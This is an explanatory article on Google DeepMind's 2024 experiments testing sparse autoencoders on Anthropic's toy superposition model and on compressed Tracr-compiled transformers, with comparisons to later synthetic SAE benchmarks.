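# Google DeepMind's 2024 tests of sparse autoencoders on Tracr-compiled transformers

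## What did the team want to test, and why on compiled models?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger network into parts that a person can understand. On 19 April 2024, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, described an attempt to test SAEs on small models whose inner workings the researchers already knew. Lewis Smith wrote up the work as "SAEs on Tracr and Toy Models", part of Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. Smith tried SAEs on an abstract toy model from the AI company Anthropic and on transformers (the type of network behind language models) that a compiler called Tracr builds from short programs.

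The toy model proved too simple to stand in for a language model. The team could not use Tracr to make the models it needed, which had to pack their variables into fewer dimensions and still run the original program.

Smith gives no score for how well an SAE recovered the features of any Tracr model, compressed or uncompressed. The only figures in the Tracr part are the sizes of one example from an earlier paper. The difficulties Smith lists all concern the compressed models themselves. Google DeepMind's shorter summary post can give the impression that the SAEs failed, because it says that the team "tried training SAEs on compressed Tracr models" and ran into difficulties.

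The update collects work that fell short of the team's bar for a paper. In the summary, the team asks readers to treat it as they would a colleague's ideas at a lab meeting. The team also expected some of it to be wrong. Smith's Tracr section is best read as an experienced group's explanation of why it gave up on an approach, supported by very little data.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

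A language model computes an activation vector, a long list of numbers, for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. A feature is a property or variable that the model represents in those numbers. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction, so that the further the vector extends along the direction for "this text is in Arabic script", for example, the more strongly the model represents that property.

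Looking for features in single neurons often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must have directions that overlap with others. When one feature is active, it interferes with the reading of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. This interference stays low if only a few features are active at a time. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), a paper by members of the same team, states the hypothesis that the model encodes M features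 in n dimensions, with M much larger than n, along directions that stay the same for all inputs, and that any one input activates only a few of them.

If this is right, then each activation vector is close to a sum of a few directions from a long list. An SAE learns the list, and it also learns how much of each direction to use for a given vector. The standard version has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

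```
encoder:   f(x) = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )
decoder:   x̂    = W_dec f(x) + b_dec
loss:      L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ ‖f(x)‖₁
```

Here x is the model's activation vector, with n entries. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_dec, multiplies by a learned matrix W_enc with M rows, and adds a second learned offset b_enc. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The result, f(x), has M nonnegative entries, most of them zero in a well-trained SAE. Each entry is the strength of one learned feature. The decoder multiplies f(x) by a second matrix, W_dec, and adds back b_dec to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i, and the M columns form the dictionary.

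The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, is the sum of the entries of f(x), multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but a count is not differentiable, so gradient-based training cannot use it. Researchers also hold each column of W_dec at length one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making f(x) any sparser, by shrinking its entries and lengthening the columns.

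A low loss does not guarantee a correct answer, as an example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues shows. Suppose a single feature has a true strength of 1, and λ, the weight on the L1 penalty, is also 1. If the SAE already has the right direction and assigns the feature a strength of f, its loss is (1 − f)² + f. The correct value, f = 1, gives a loss of 1, but the loss is lowest at f = 1/2, where it is 3/4. The L1 penalty therefore makes SAEs systematically underestimate how strong their features are, an effect known as shrinkage.

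### Why a language model is a hard place to judge an SAE

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an SAE's dictionary, so researchers use indirect measures. They count how many features are active on an average input. They also replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model's predictions get. An SAE can do well on both measures and still have a dictionary that the model does not use. Elsewhere in the update, Smith says that the aim is to find the features the model actually uses, and that this is hard to measure and optimise for.

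Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working, but found nothing satisfactory. In one plausible but misleading check, they had a language model explain each learned feature and then use the explanation to predict where the feature would be active. SAE features from a transformer with randomised weights, which had learned nothing, got a higher median score than those from the trained transformer. Many of the features from the random network responded to just one token, which made them trivial to explain. Human inspection did favour the trained network, but it is slow.

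Even the right size for the dictionary is unclear. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons, and they suggest there may be no correct number of features to find. Experiments also take a long time. They used about 8 billion activation vectors to train an SAE on that one-layer model, and a researcher comparing ten training methods has to do a training run of roughly that size for each.

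Smith cites both the unknown features and the slow feedback as reasons for turning to small models with a ground truth. In these models, the features or computations are known in advance, so one can check a method's output against them. This was a reasonable choice in early 2024. Bricken and colleagues call toy models of this kind crucial to their early progress.

### RASP and Tracr

Anthropic's toy model provides a ground truth, but its features don't stand for anything. If an SAE misses one, there is nothing more to say about what it missed. Smith wanted a model that does something interpretable, so that researchers could look at its program and see which variable the SAE had found or missed.

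Tracr offered this, and it was readily available because David Lindner had produced it while he was an intern with the team. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested that researchers could compress a compiled model so that its variables overlap, then try to reverse the overlap with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs.

Tracr starts from a program in RASP, a small language whose operations were designed to match the parts of a transformer (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021, *Thinking Like Transformers*). A transformer has two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, using one or more attention heads that work in parallel. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. Both kinds read from the residual stream, which holds a vector at each token position, and add their results to it.

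A RASP program begins with two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on). Elementwise operations, such as checking whether each token is an "x", work on every position separately and correspond to MLP layers. Moving information between positions takes two steps. `select` compares every pair of positions and produces a table of which positions each one should look at, and `aggregate` averages a value over the selected positions. A select-aggregate pair corresponds to an attention head. Weiss and colleagues used such programs to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, and they trained transformers to imitate them. Tracr produces the weights directly from the program, without training.

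The main example in the Tracr paper, and the one to which Smith returns, is a three-line program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Weiss and colleagues had written a more general version to help check whether brackets balance, where it computes the fractions of opening and closing brackets so far.

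To compile the program, Tracr first turns it into a graph, with `tokens` and `indices` at the start, a node for each operation, and the output at the end. It then works out which values each node can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. For example, with a vocabulary of two letters and inputs of three tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.

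Tracr requires the possible values because of how it stores variables. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others (a "one-hot" code). A numerical variable gets a single dimension, which holds its value.

Each node then becomes a piece of network. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block, which acts as a lookup table for categorical variables. A select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head. The `select` table determines where the head attends, and `aggregate` determines what it averages and where it puts the result. Tracr assigns these pieces to layers so that each runs after the pieces it depends on. It gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and reserves that subspace throughout the network. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices. DeepMind's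 documentation for the code notes that Tracr calculates the weights without gradient descent.

### A worked example: "x a c x"

On the input "x a c x", the compiled program computes the following values:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `indices` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| positions that `prevs` selects | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

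The comparison in `prevs` is "less than or equal to", so each position counts itself, and the first "x" gets 1 out of 1. At the last position, two of the four tokens are "x", which gives 1/2.

The model's actual input begins with an extra token that marks the start of the sequence. These averages exclude that token (otherwise the first value would be 1/2), and the model writes no `frac_prevs` value at its position. Tracr requires the marker because a head's attention weights always add up to one, so a head that should select nothing still has to put its weight on some token.

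The compiled model has four layers. The first MLP layer computes `is_x`, and the second attention layer computes `frac_prevs`. The first attention layer and the final MLP layer do nothing; they are there because Tracr builds its transformers from blocks of one attention layer followed by one MLP layer.

The residual stream has 14 dimensions, each labeled by Lindner and colleagues. Twelve hold the input. Six of these are for the token (a, b, c, x, the beginning marker and a padding token), five are for the position (0 to 4), and one always contains 1, which the layers use as a constant. The remaining two hold the computed variables, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. At the end of the run, the vector for the token "a" has a 1 in the dimensions for "a", position 1 and the constant, and 1/2 in the dimension for `frac_prevs`. Its other ten entries are zero.

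### The obstacle: no superposition

An SAE researcher can check results against this model because its computation and the meaning of every dimension are known. But the model has no superposition. Its 14 dimensions hold 14 orthogonal features, so the features don't interfere with one another and anyone can read them off from the individual entries. SAEs are meant for vectors in which the feature directions overlap and the individual entries make little sense.

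Smith therefore calls SAEs on ordinary Tracr models an interesting "sanity check" but a poor way to study superposition. Failure there would be a warning about the method, but success wouldn't show that an SAE could separate features that overlap. Lindner and colleagues had similarly cautioned that a good result on a compiled model is a minimum bar for any interpretability tool, partly because a tool might exploit the alignment between features and dimensions. They mention that rotating the residual stream could hide this alignment, but rotation preserves right angles, so it would not create superposition.

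Even the sanity check can be ambiguous. After the first MLP layer, the dimensions for the token "x" and for `is_x` are both 1 wherever the input has an "x" and both 0 everywhere else. An SAE that reconstructs them exactly with two separate dictionary directions incurs an L1 penalty of 2λ, while a single diagonal direction gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. The standard loss therefore favours a dictionary that merges two variables the program keeps separate, and a researcher scoring that dictionary against the program would have to decide whether to count the merger as an error.

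A proper test needed a model that still ran a known program but whose variables overlapped. Smith's team tried to make one using a method that Lindner and colleagues had published, which compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a learned matrix.

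## What happened on the simplest toy model?

Smith began with the model from Anthropic's 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition* (TMS). It compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and tries to get the original list back. Each input x has one entry per feature. Most entries are zero, and the others are random numbers from a uniform distribution, independent of one another. The model multiplies x by a learned matrix W, which has fewer rows than columns, and then reads the features back:

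```
compress:    h  =  W x
read back:   x̂  =  ReLU( Wᵀ h + b )
```

Training adjusts W and the offset b so that x̂ comes close to x. Column i of W is then the direction that represents feature i in the short vector h, so researchers know all the true directions. Smith trained SAEs on h alone. An SAE succeeded if its dictionary matched the columns of W.

The smallest case has two features in one dimension. With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, h is the first feature minus the second. If only the first is active, at 0.8, h is 0.8 and the model correctly outputs 0.8 and 0. If only the second is active, at 0.5, h is −0.5 and the model correctly outputs 0 and 0.5. If both are active at those strengths, h is 0.3 and the model wrongly outputs 0.3 and 0. Sparse features are rarely active together, so this error is rare enough to be tolerable.

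An SAE encoder and the step that reads the features back have the same form, with a matrix, an offset and a ReLU. Training has therefore already arranged the features so that something very like an SAE encoder can find them, which may partly explain why SAEs do so well here. Nothing guarantees this arrangement in a language model.

### Mean max cosine similarity

To compare a dictionary with the true directions, Smith used mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, had used the same score at the AI safety company Conjecture. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. MMCS takes each true direction, finds the most similar direction in the dictionary, and averages the results:

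```
MMCS  =  (1/N) · Σᵢ  maxⱼ  cos( true direction i , learned direction j )
```

Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap, and an SAE has learned (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| | learned (1, 0) | learned (0, 1) | best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| true (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| true (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The MMCS is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9, which sounds better than it is, because the SAE found one feature but missed the other by about 37 degrees. If both learned directions were (1, 0), the score would still be 0.8, because two true features can share a match. Learned directions that aren't the best match for any true feature don't affect the score, so 18 evenly spaced directions in a plane would score at least 0.98 without any training. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledged that the score doesn't account for redundant copies of a feature and planned to look for a better one.

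### What Smith found

SAEs typically recovered the TMS features perfectly without resampling or ghost grads, two techniques that SAEs on language models tend to need to deal with dead features. Dead features are dictionary entries that have stopped activating on any input. They get no gradient through the ReLU, so ordinary training cannot revive them. Resampling periodically resets their weights to point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Ghost grads, a method from Anthropic, adds a term to the loss that gives dead features a gradient.

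Recovery became harder when the ratio of features to dimensions was high enough. Smith needed resampling to get a high MMCS in some of these configurations, but was unsure how much this meant. Smith gives no model sizes or scores for any of the TMS runs.

Smith also found a sharp "cliff" at the true number of features when varying the width of the dictionary and the weight on the sparsity penalty. Researchers could use a cliff like this in language models to decide how large a dictionary to train. Google DeepMind's team had never seen one as clean in those models, although its SAE experiments by then covered models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

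Smith concluded that TMS was not a promising place to develop SAE training methods "without significant alterations to the toy model". The results support this, since a technique such as resampling can't improve on a plain SAE that already finds every feature. Researchers can also learn little from the occasional miss, because TMS features have no meaning. In its summary, the team called the model "too toy to be an interesting proxy for language models".

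### The precedent for the transition

Smith cites the report by Sharkey and colleagues as an example of the cliff. They generated vectors directly, as sparse sums of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, instead of training a TMS model. Some features were more frequent than others, and some tended to occur together. An SAE with the right sparsity penalty recovered nearly all the features, even when its dictionary was up to eight times as large as the true one.

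Sharkey and colleagues then looked for ways to identify the right dictionary size without knowing the true features. Dead features almost never appeared in dictionaries at or below the true size, but did appear in larger ones. When they compared each dictionary with larger ones, the match was closest if the smaller dictionary had the right size. They reasoned that two SAEs that agree have probably both found the true features, since a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* later repeated these toy-data experiments with public code.

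The same signs were not clear in a small six-layer language model. In the layer that the report describes in detail, even the largest dictionaries had no dead features, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. This is weak evidence about language models in general. Sharkey later suspected that the team had trained these SAEs too briefly, and regretted dividing the sparsity penalty by the dictionary size, which made good settings harder to find. Smith's 2024 remark is stronger evidence because it is based on many more SAEs.

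One plausible reason for the missing cliff is that features in a language model differ enormously in frequency. If all features were equally common, each new dictionary entry would reduce the error by about the same amount until the features ran out, and then the improvement would stop. But when each new feature is rarer than the last, the improvement fades gradually, so there is no clear point at which to stop adding entries.

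### SynthSAEBench: more features, with structure

Smith left open whether an altered toy model would be more useful. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built synthetic data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at a time. The most frequent features occur in up to 40% of inputs and the rarest in about 0.05%. The data also include correlations, and two-thirds of the features belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent are never active together.

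Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 dictionary entries, a quarter of the true number, because they expect any SAE on a language model to have fewer entries than the model has features. They treated each entry as a detector for the true feature closest to it and scored it by F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the detector is active) and recall (how often the detector is active when the feature is present). The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. It requires the first part of the dictionary to be able to reconstruct the input by itself. Supervised probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the true labels, reached 0.974.

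The high probe score shows that a linear readout can extract the information. However, the comparison slightly favours the probes, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested them only on the 4,096 most frequent features and tuned a separate threshold for each, whereas an SAE entry counted as active whenever it was above zero.

Some difficulties missing from TMS return in these data. Two of the newer SAE designs had dead features at low activity levels, even with an extra loss term meant to revive them. Good reconstruction was also no longer a reliable sign of good features. A matching pursuit SAE, which picks its dictionary directions one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, reconstructed the data best but scored poorly on feature recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, its reconstructions improved while its features got worse.

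Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that an SAE design that fails when every feature is a linear direction is unlikely to work on a language model. They also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs rather than the assumption that features are linear. The results support only part of this conclusion. They show that SAEs can fail even when the assumption holds, but a language model may also break the assumption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be linear, that their correlations and hierarchy are simplified, and that nobody knows the right number of features or amount of overlap to use.

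### "Sanity Checks": heavy overlap and rare features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left out correlation and hierarchy but packed the features much more tightly, with 3,200 in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct dictionary size and average number of active features, so too small a dictionary cannot explain a failure.

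Google DeepMind tested four sparse autoencoder designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero when its activation falls below a learned threshold.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit allows fewer alternative solutions during training.

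In a second version, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to about 1 in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, with about 71% of the variance explained. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the rarer half for less than 1%. An SAE that misses the rarer half therefore loses almost nothing in reconstruction.

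### Why the results differ

| | Sharkey and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| true features | 512 | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| dimensions | 256 | 768 | 100 |
| features per dimension | 2 | 21 | 32 |
| cosine with the most similar other feature | about 0.20 | about 0.15 | about 0.36 |
| frequencies | unequal | unequal | equal or very unequal |
| correlation | yes | yes | no |
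| hierarchy | no | yes | no |
| dictionary size relative to the truth | varied | one quarter | equal |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the overlap of 0.15. The other two figures come from a formula they give for random directions. Overlap depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features, so SynthSAEBench has less overlap than the 2022 data despite having ten times as many features per dimension.

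The difference affects how well any linear encoder can do. Suppose an encoder already has the true directions and measures each feature by its dot product with the input. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, the 20 or so active features, each with a strength of about 1, add noise of about √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 to every reading. By chance, around 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would look stronger than a typical active one. In SynthSAEBench, the noise is about √(34/768) ≈ 0.21 of a typical feature's strength, and this almost never happens.

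On SynthSAEBench, SAEs detect features less accurately than the probes show is possible. Korznikov and colleagues trained no probes on their synthetic data, so it is unclear how accurately an encoder could detect the features there. TopK learned the feature directions in the equal-frequency version, which shows that they are learnable, so the other three designs failed on the same data because of their design or training.

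Korznikov and colleagues list as a limitation that their features are independent. They argue that more realistic data would only be harder, because three designs failed even without correlations. That is reasonable for correlation, but the heavy interference in their data also makes the task harder, and a language model with thousands of dimensions may have less interference.

They also tried their SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again did best. Matryoshka had the lowest MMCS, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best of five designs, which did not include TopK. The teams used different scores and training recipes, so the ranking of designs appears to depend on these choices even when the data come from the same source.

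### Using known features to check the benchmarks

A method that does best on synthetic data may not do best on a language model, which was Smith's concern about TMS. Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's lead an artifact of their simplified set-up. As evidence, they trained TopK SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B while holding the encoder or the dictionary at or near random starting values. These SAEs stayed competitive with a normally trained TopK SAE on standard measures.

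The same thing happened with other designs. The best handicapped SAEs scored 0.69 at detecting concepts from a single feature, compared with 0.72 for normally trained SAEs, and 0.73 at editing facts that the model recalls, compared with 0.72. The normally trained SAEs were significantly better in about two-thirds of the comparisons on these two measures. Still, if the measures barely distinguish learned features from nearly random ones, we can't use them to tell whether TopK's advantage carries over to Gemma either.

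Synthetic data can help with this problem by letting researchers test the measures themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He also built a perfect SAE by hand from the true directions and the exact feature strengths. He then made synthetic versions of three tests from SAEBench, a standard suite for SAEs on language models, and checked whether better SAEs got better scores.

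Sparse probing, which measures how well a few SAE features can detect a concept, did reasonably well. For concepts that corresponded to a single feature within the SAE's range, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true quality of the dictionary when the probe could use four features. Targeted probe perturbation, which removes the features most relevant to one class and checks whether other classes are unaffected, had about zero correlation with dictionary quality at its usual setting. Spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting features can remove a bias from a classifier, ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Its correlation with dictionary quality was 0.65 at the usual setting of 10 deleted features, but −0.64 at 500.

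Chanin cautions that a test that passes on synthetic data could still be biased on a language model. He also had to leave out two SAEBench tests. One uses a language model to describe each feature in words, and the other changes features to see how a language model's answers change. Neither works on SynthSAEBench, because its features have no meaning and no model computes anything with them.

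## Why did compressed Tracr models fail as a test bed?

Smith's team wanted a model that combined the overlapping features of a TMS model with the program of a compiled Tracr model, since neither kind has both. They hoped to get one with the compression method of Lindner and colleagues, which trains a single matrix and leaves the rest of the compiled model unchanged.

### The compression method

Suppose the compiled model's residual stream has D dimensions and the compressed one has d, where d is smaller than D. The matrix W has D rows and d columns. Lindner and colleagues write vectors as rows, so a layer's output h enters the compressed stream as hW, and a layer that reads the compressed vector r receives rWᵀ:

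```
write:   r   =  h W       (D entries become d entries)
read:    h′  =  r Wᵀ      (d entries become D entries)
```

Row i of W is the direction that represents the i-th original dimension. Every layer uses the same W, and all the weights Tracr generated stay frozen.

A write followed by a read multiplies a vector by WWᵀ, which has D rows and D columns. Its diagonal entries show how strongly the compressed model keeps each original dimension, and its other entries show how much one dimension leaks into another. If WWᵀ were the identity matrix, the layers would notice no change. That is impossible when d is smaller than D, so training has to find a W whose errors do little harm. The loss has two parts:

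```
L(W)     =  average over inputs x of  [ L_out + L_layer ]

L_out    =  loss( f(x), f̂(x) )
L_layer  =  Σᵢ ‖ hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x) ‖²
```

Here f(x) is the compiled model's final output and hᵢ(x) is the output of its layer i. Hats mark the same quantities in the compressed model. L_out is the squared error for programs that output a number and the cross-entropy, which measures how little probability a model gives to the right answer, for programs that output a category. L_layer is included because the compressed model could reach the right answers by different steps from the compiled model's. Lindner and colleagues weighted the two parts equally and got similar results with other weightings. A run took one to four hours on two CPU cores, so the method offered the quick feedback Smith wanted.

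### What Lindner and colleagues found

The DeepMind team compressed two programs. In the first, the "x"-counting program `frac_prevs`, they shrank the residual stream from 14 dimensions to about 6 with almost no loss of performance, but the error grew below that.

Lindner and colleagues checked which of the original dimensions survived compression to d = 8. The compressed model dropped the entries for the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program never uses. The entries for "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had dimensions to themselves, although "x" and `is_x` shared some space, presumably because they carry nearly the same information. The position entries overlapped with one another, which fits the usual account of superposition, since only one of them is active at a time. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, made a different selection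 because it ignores which dimensions the program uses.

The second program, `sort_unique`, sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, stores the count in a variable called `target_pos`, and moves the number to that position. For the list 3, 1, 2, the target positions are 2, 0 and 1.

The compressed `sort_unique` model was almost perfectly accurate. To check whether it still worked the same way, Lindner and colleagues compared each layer's output with that of the compiled model. The average cosine similarity stayed around 0.8, well below 1. They traced the difference to `target_pos`, which the compiled model stores as a one-hot code. The compressed model seems to have stored the position as a single number along one dimension instead.

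Lindner and colleagues called this a setback, because the compiler's labels no longer described the model exactly, but also an opportunity, because such discrepancies might reveal how networks tend to represent a computation. Only the setback mattered for Smith's purpose, since the labels were the reason for using Tracr.

### Freer schemes can learn a new algorithm

Using the same W everywhere is artificial. Lindner and colleagues had considered alternatives, such as a different matrix for each layer or separate matrices for reading and writing. They noted that this extra freedom might make the models more realistic but would do less to enforce the known computation. Smith considered most such schemes too dangerous to use.

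The formula for an MLP layer shows why. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix W₁, applies a ReLU (written σ), and multiplies by a second matrix W₂. Now let the model read through a trainable matrix B and write through a separate trainable matrix A:

```
frozen layer:         x   →   σ( x W₁ ) W₂
with separate maps:   r   →   σ( r B W₁ ) W₂ A   =   σ( r W₁′ ) W₂′

                      where  W₁′ = B W₁   and   W₂′ = W₂ A
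```

W₁ and W₂ never change, but training can change W₁′ and W₂′ through B and A. In Smith's words, "you have basically created an MLP layer with trainable weights".

This is strictly true only if the columns of W₁ and the rows of W₂ are linearly independent. B can then make W₁′ any matrix, and A can do the same for W₂′. Independence requires the layer to have no more hidden units than the residual stream has dimensions. Many Tracr layers don't meet the independence condition. The first MLP layer of `frac_prevs` writes to a single dimension, `is_x`, so every row of W₂ is a multiple of the same vector, and A can only change where that one output goes.

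Even so, limited freedom can be enough to change the program. B could put the entry for "a" where the frozen layer reads the entry for "x", and the layer would then compute `is_a`. If every layer has its own B and A, this can happen without changing anything else in the model. With one shared W, any mix-up of "a" and "x" in one place would occur everywhere. Sharing the matrix therefore helps prevent such changes, but `sort_unique` shows that it doesn't always prevent them.

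### A categorical loss can favour larger numbers

Smith's team also had trouble with the original scheme. For programs with categorical outputs, W often ended up with one singular value much larger than the others, meaning that it stretched vectors much more along one direction than along the directions perpendicular to it. Nothing in the original algorithms seemed to require this.

Smith suspected that the model was lowering its loss by scaling up its output. A categorical model produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose that there are two possible answers and the first is correct:

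| logits | probability of the correct answer | cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 0.31 |
| (5, 0) | 0.993 | 0.007 |

Both models choose the same answer, but the second has a much lower loss. A vector passes through W twice, once when a layer writes it and once when the output step reads it, so stretching a direction by √5 (about 2.2) is enough to turn a 1 into a 5. Tracr leaves plenty of room for this kind of improvement. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that Tracr sets the weights to produce the right label and does not minimise cross-entropy.

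The explanation is plausible, but it depends on the training target. If the compressed model is trained to predict the correct label, a larger logit for that label always lowers the loss. If it is trained to match the compiled model's probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, logits of (1, 0) give the lowest possible cross-entropy, 0.58, while (5, 0) gives 1.35. Training on the probabilities should therefore remove the incentive to enlarge the logits, so this looks like the easiest of the team's difficulties to fix.

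If uncorrected, W's stretching of some directions would distort a test of SAEs. An SAE's reconstruction loss is a squared distance, so when W stretches a direction by a factor of five, the same relative error along it adds 25 times as much to the loss. The SAE could then achieve a low loss while reconstructing most of the program's variables badly.

### Much of the shrinkage comes from redundancy

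Smith found it surprisingly hard to get an interesting amount of overlap between variables while keeping good performance. Tracr models do compress, but often because they contain information the program doesn't need or store information wastefully.

The 14 dimensions of `frac_prevs` are a good example:

| dimensions | number | does the program need them? |
|---|---|---|
| tokens "a", "b", "c" and padding | 4 | no |
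| token "x" | 1 | yes |
| beginning marker | 1 | yes |
| positions 0 to 4 | 5 | yes |
| constant 1 | 1 | yes, but other entries determine it |
| `is_x` | 1 | yes |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | yes |

Dropping the four unused token entries leaves ten dimensions. The constant doesn't need its own dimension either. Every ordinary token has a 1 in exactly one position entry, and the beginning marker has a 1 in its own entry, so a layer can recover the constant by adding these entries. A suitable W can therefore compress the model to nine dimensions and still run the program exactly, with no interference. Lindner and colleagues saved eight dimensions by going from 14 to 6. Removing unused and redundant dimensions could account for at least five of those, which leaves at most three for superposition to explain.

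Shortening one-hot codes can also free dimensions. Replacing five position entries with a single number would free four, again without superposition, but it would change the encoding the program specifies.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, later measured the redundancy in two other Tracr programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that sorts it. They compressed the models with a version of the same method and trained SAEs on those that reached perfect accuracy. From each SAE they calculated a number of "effective features", which is high when many features share the activity evenly and low when a few dominate. By their definition, a model has superposition if this number exceeds the number of dimensions.

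The compiled reversal program had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, and the sorting program had about 10 effective features. Transformers that Bereska and colleagues trained from scratch on the same tasks converged to the same numbers. As the team compressed the Tracr models further, the number of dimensions fell until it matched the number of effective features. Beyond that point the effective features fell too, so the models never had more effective features than dimensions, and performance eventually collapsed.

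This supports Smith's account, but Bereska and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. Their measure gives little weight to rare features, so it could miss a small amount of overlap. It also relies on an SAE to count the features, so using it to test SAEs would be circular.

### Frozen layers tolerate little interference

The compression method itself makes overlap between features harmful. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a ReLU follows the read step and can remove small errors. The method of Lindner and colleagues has no such ReLU, so a frozen attention head receives all the interference.

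If a version of `frac_prevs` had only three positions, they could be compressed into two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. A layer that should read position 1 as (0, 1, 0) would then read it as (−1/2, 1, −1/2). The attention head at position 1 should give positions 0, 1 and 2 scores of 1, 1 and 0, and then average over the first two, but the distorted vectors would give scores of 0, 3/4 and −3/4.

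Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100 by default, so that a head spreads its attention evenly over the selected tokens and ignores the others. Here, this puts nearly all the attention on position 1. On the input "x a", the model would output 0 for the second token, but the correct answer is 1/2.

Training can find better arrangements than this one, but even a difference of 0.05 between two tokens that should count equally becomes 5 after the multiplication, which gives one token about 150 times as much attention as the other. The missing ReLU can't be the whole explanation, because Bereska and colleagues added one to the read step so that small interference terms could cancel, and their models still resisted superposition.

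### Two readings of `frac_prevs`

In 2023, Lindner and colleagues wrote that the compressed `frac_prevs` model solved the task essentially as well as the original once it had about six dimensions. Smith agreed in 2024 that the loss in this example was reasonably low. But after inspecting such models by hand, the team was not convinced that they were faithfully running the original algorithm. Smith added that "in a sense they can't be", because, unlike the program, the compressed models are not always right.

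The two readings are compatible, because a model can have a low average error and still give wrong answers. With up to five tokens, the possible outputs of `frac_prevs` include 1/5 and 1/4, which are 0.05 apart. A model that outputs 0.23 when the answer is 0.20 has a squared error of 0.0009, but its output is closer to 1/4 than to 1/5. Lindner and colleagues were asking whether compression preserved performance, for which a small error is acceptable, while Smith needed models that still ran the program.

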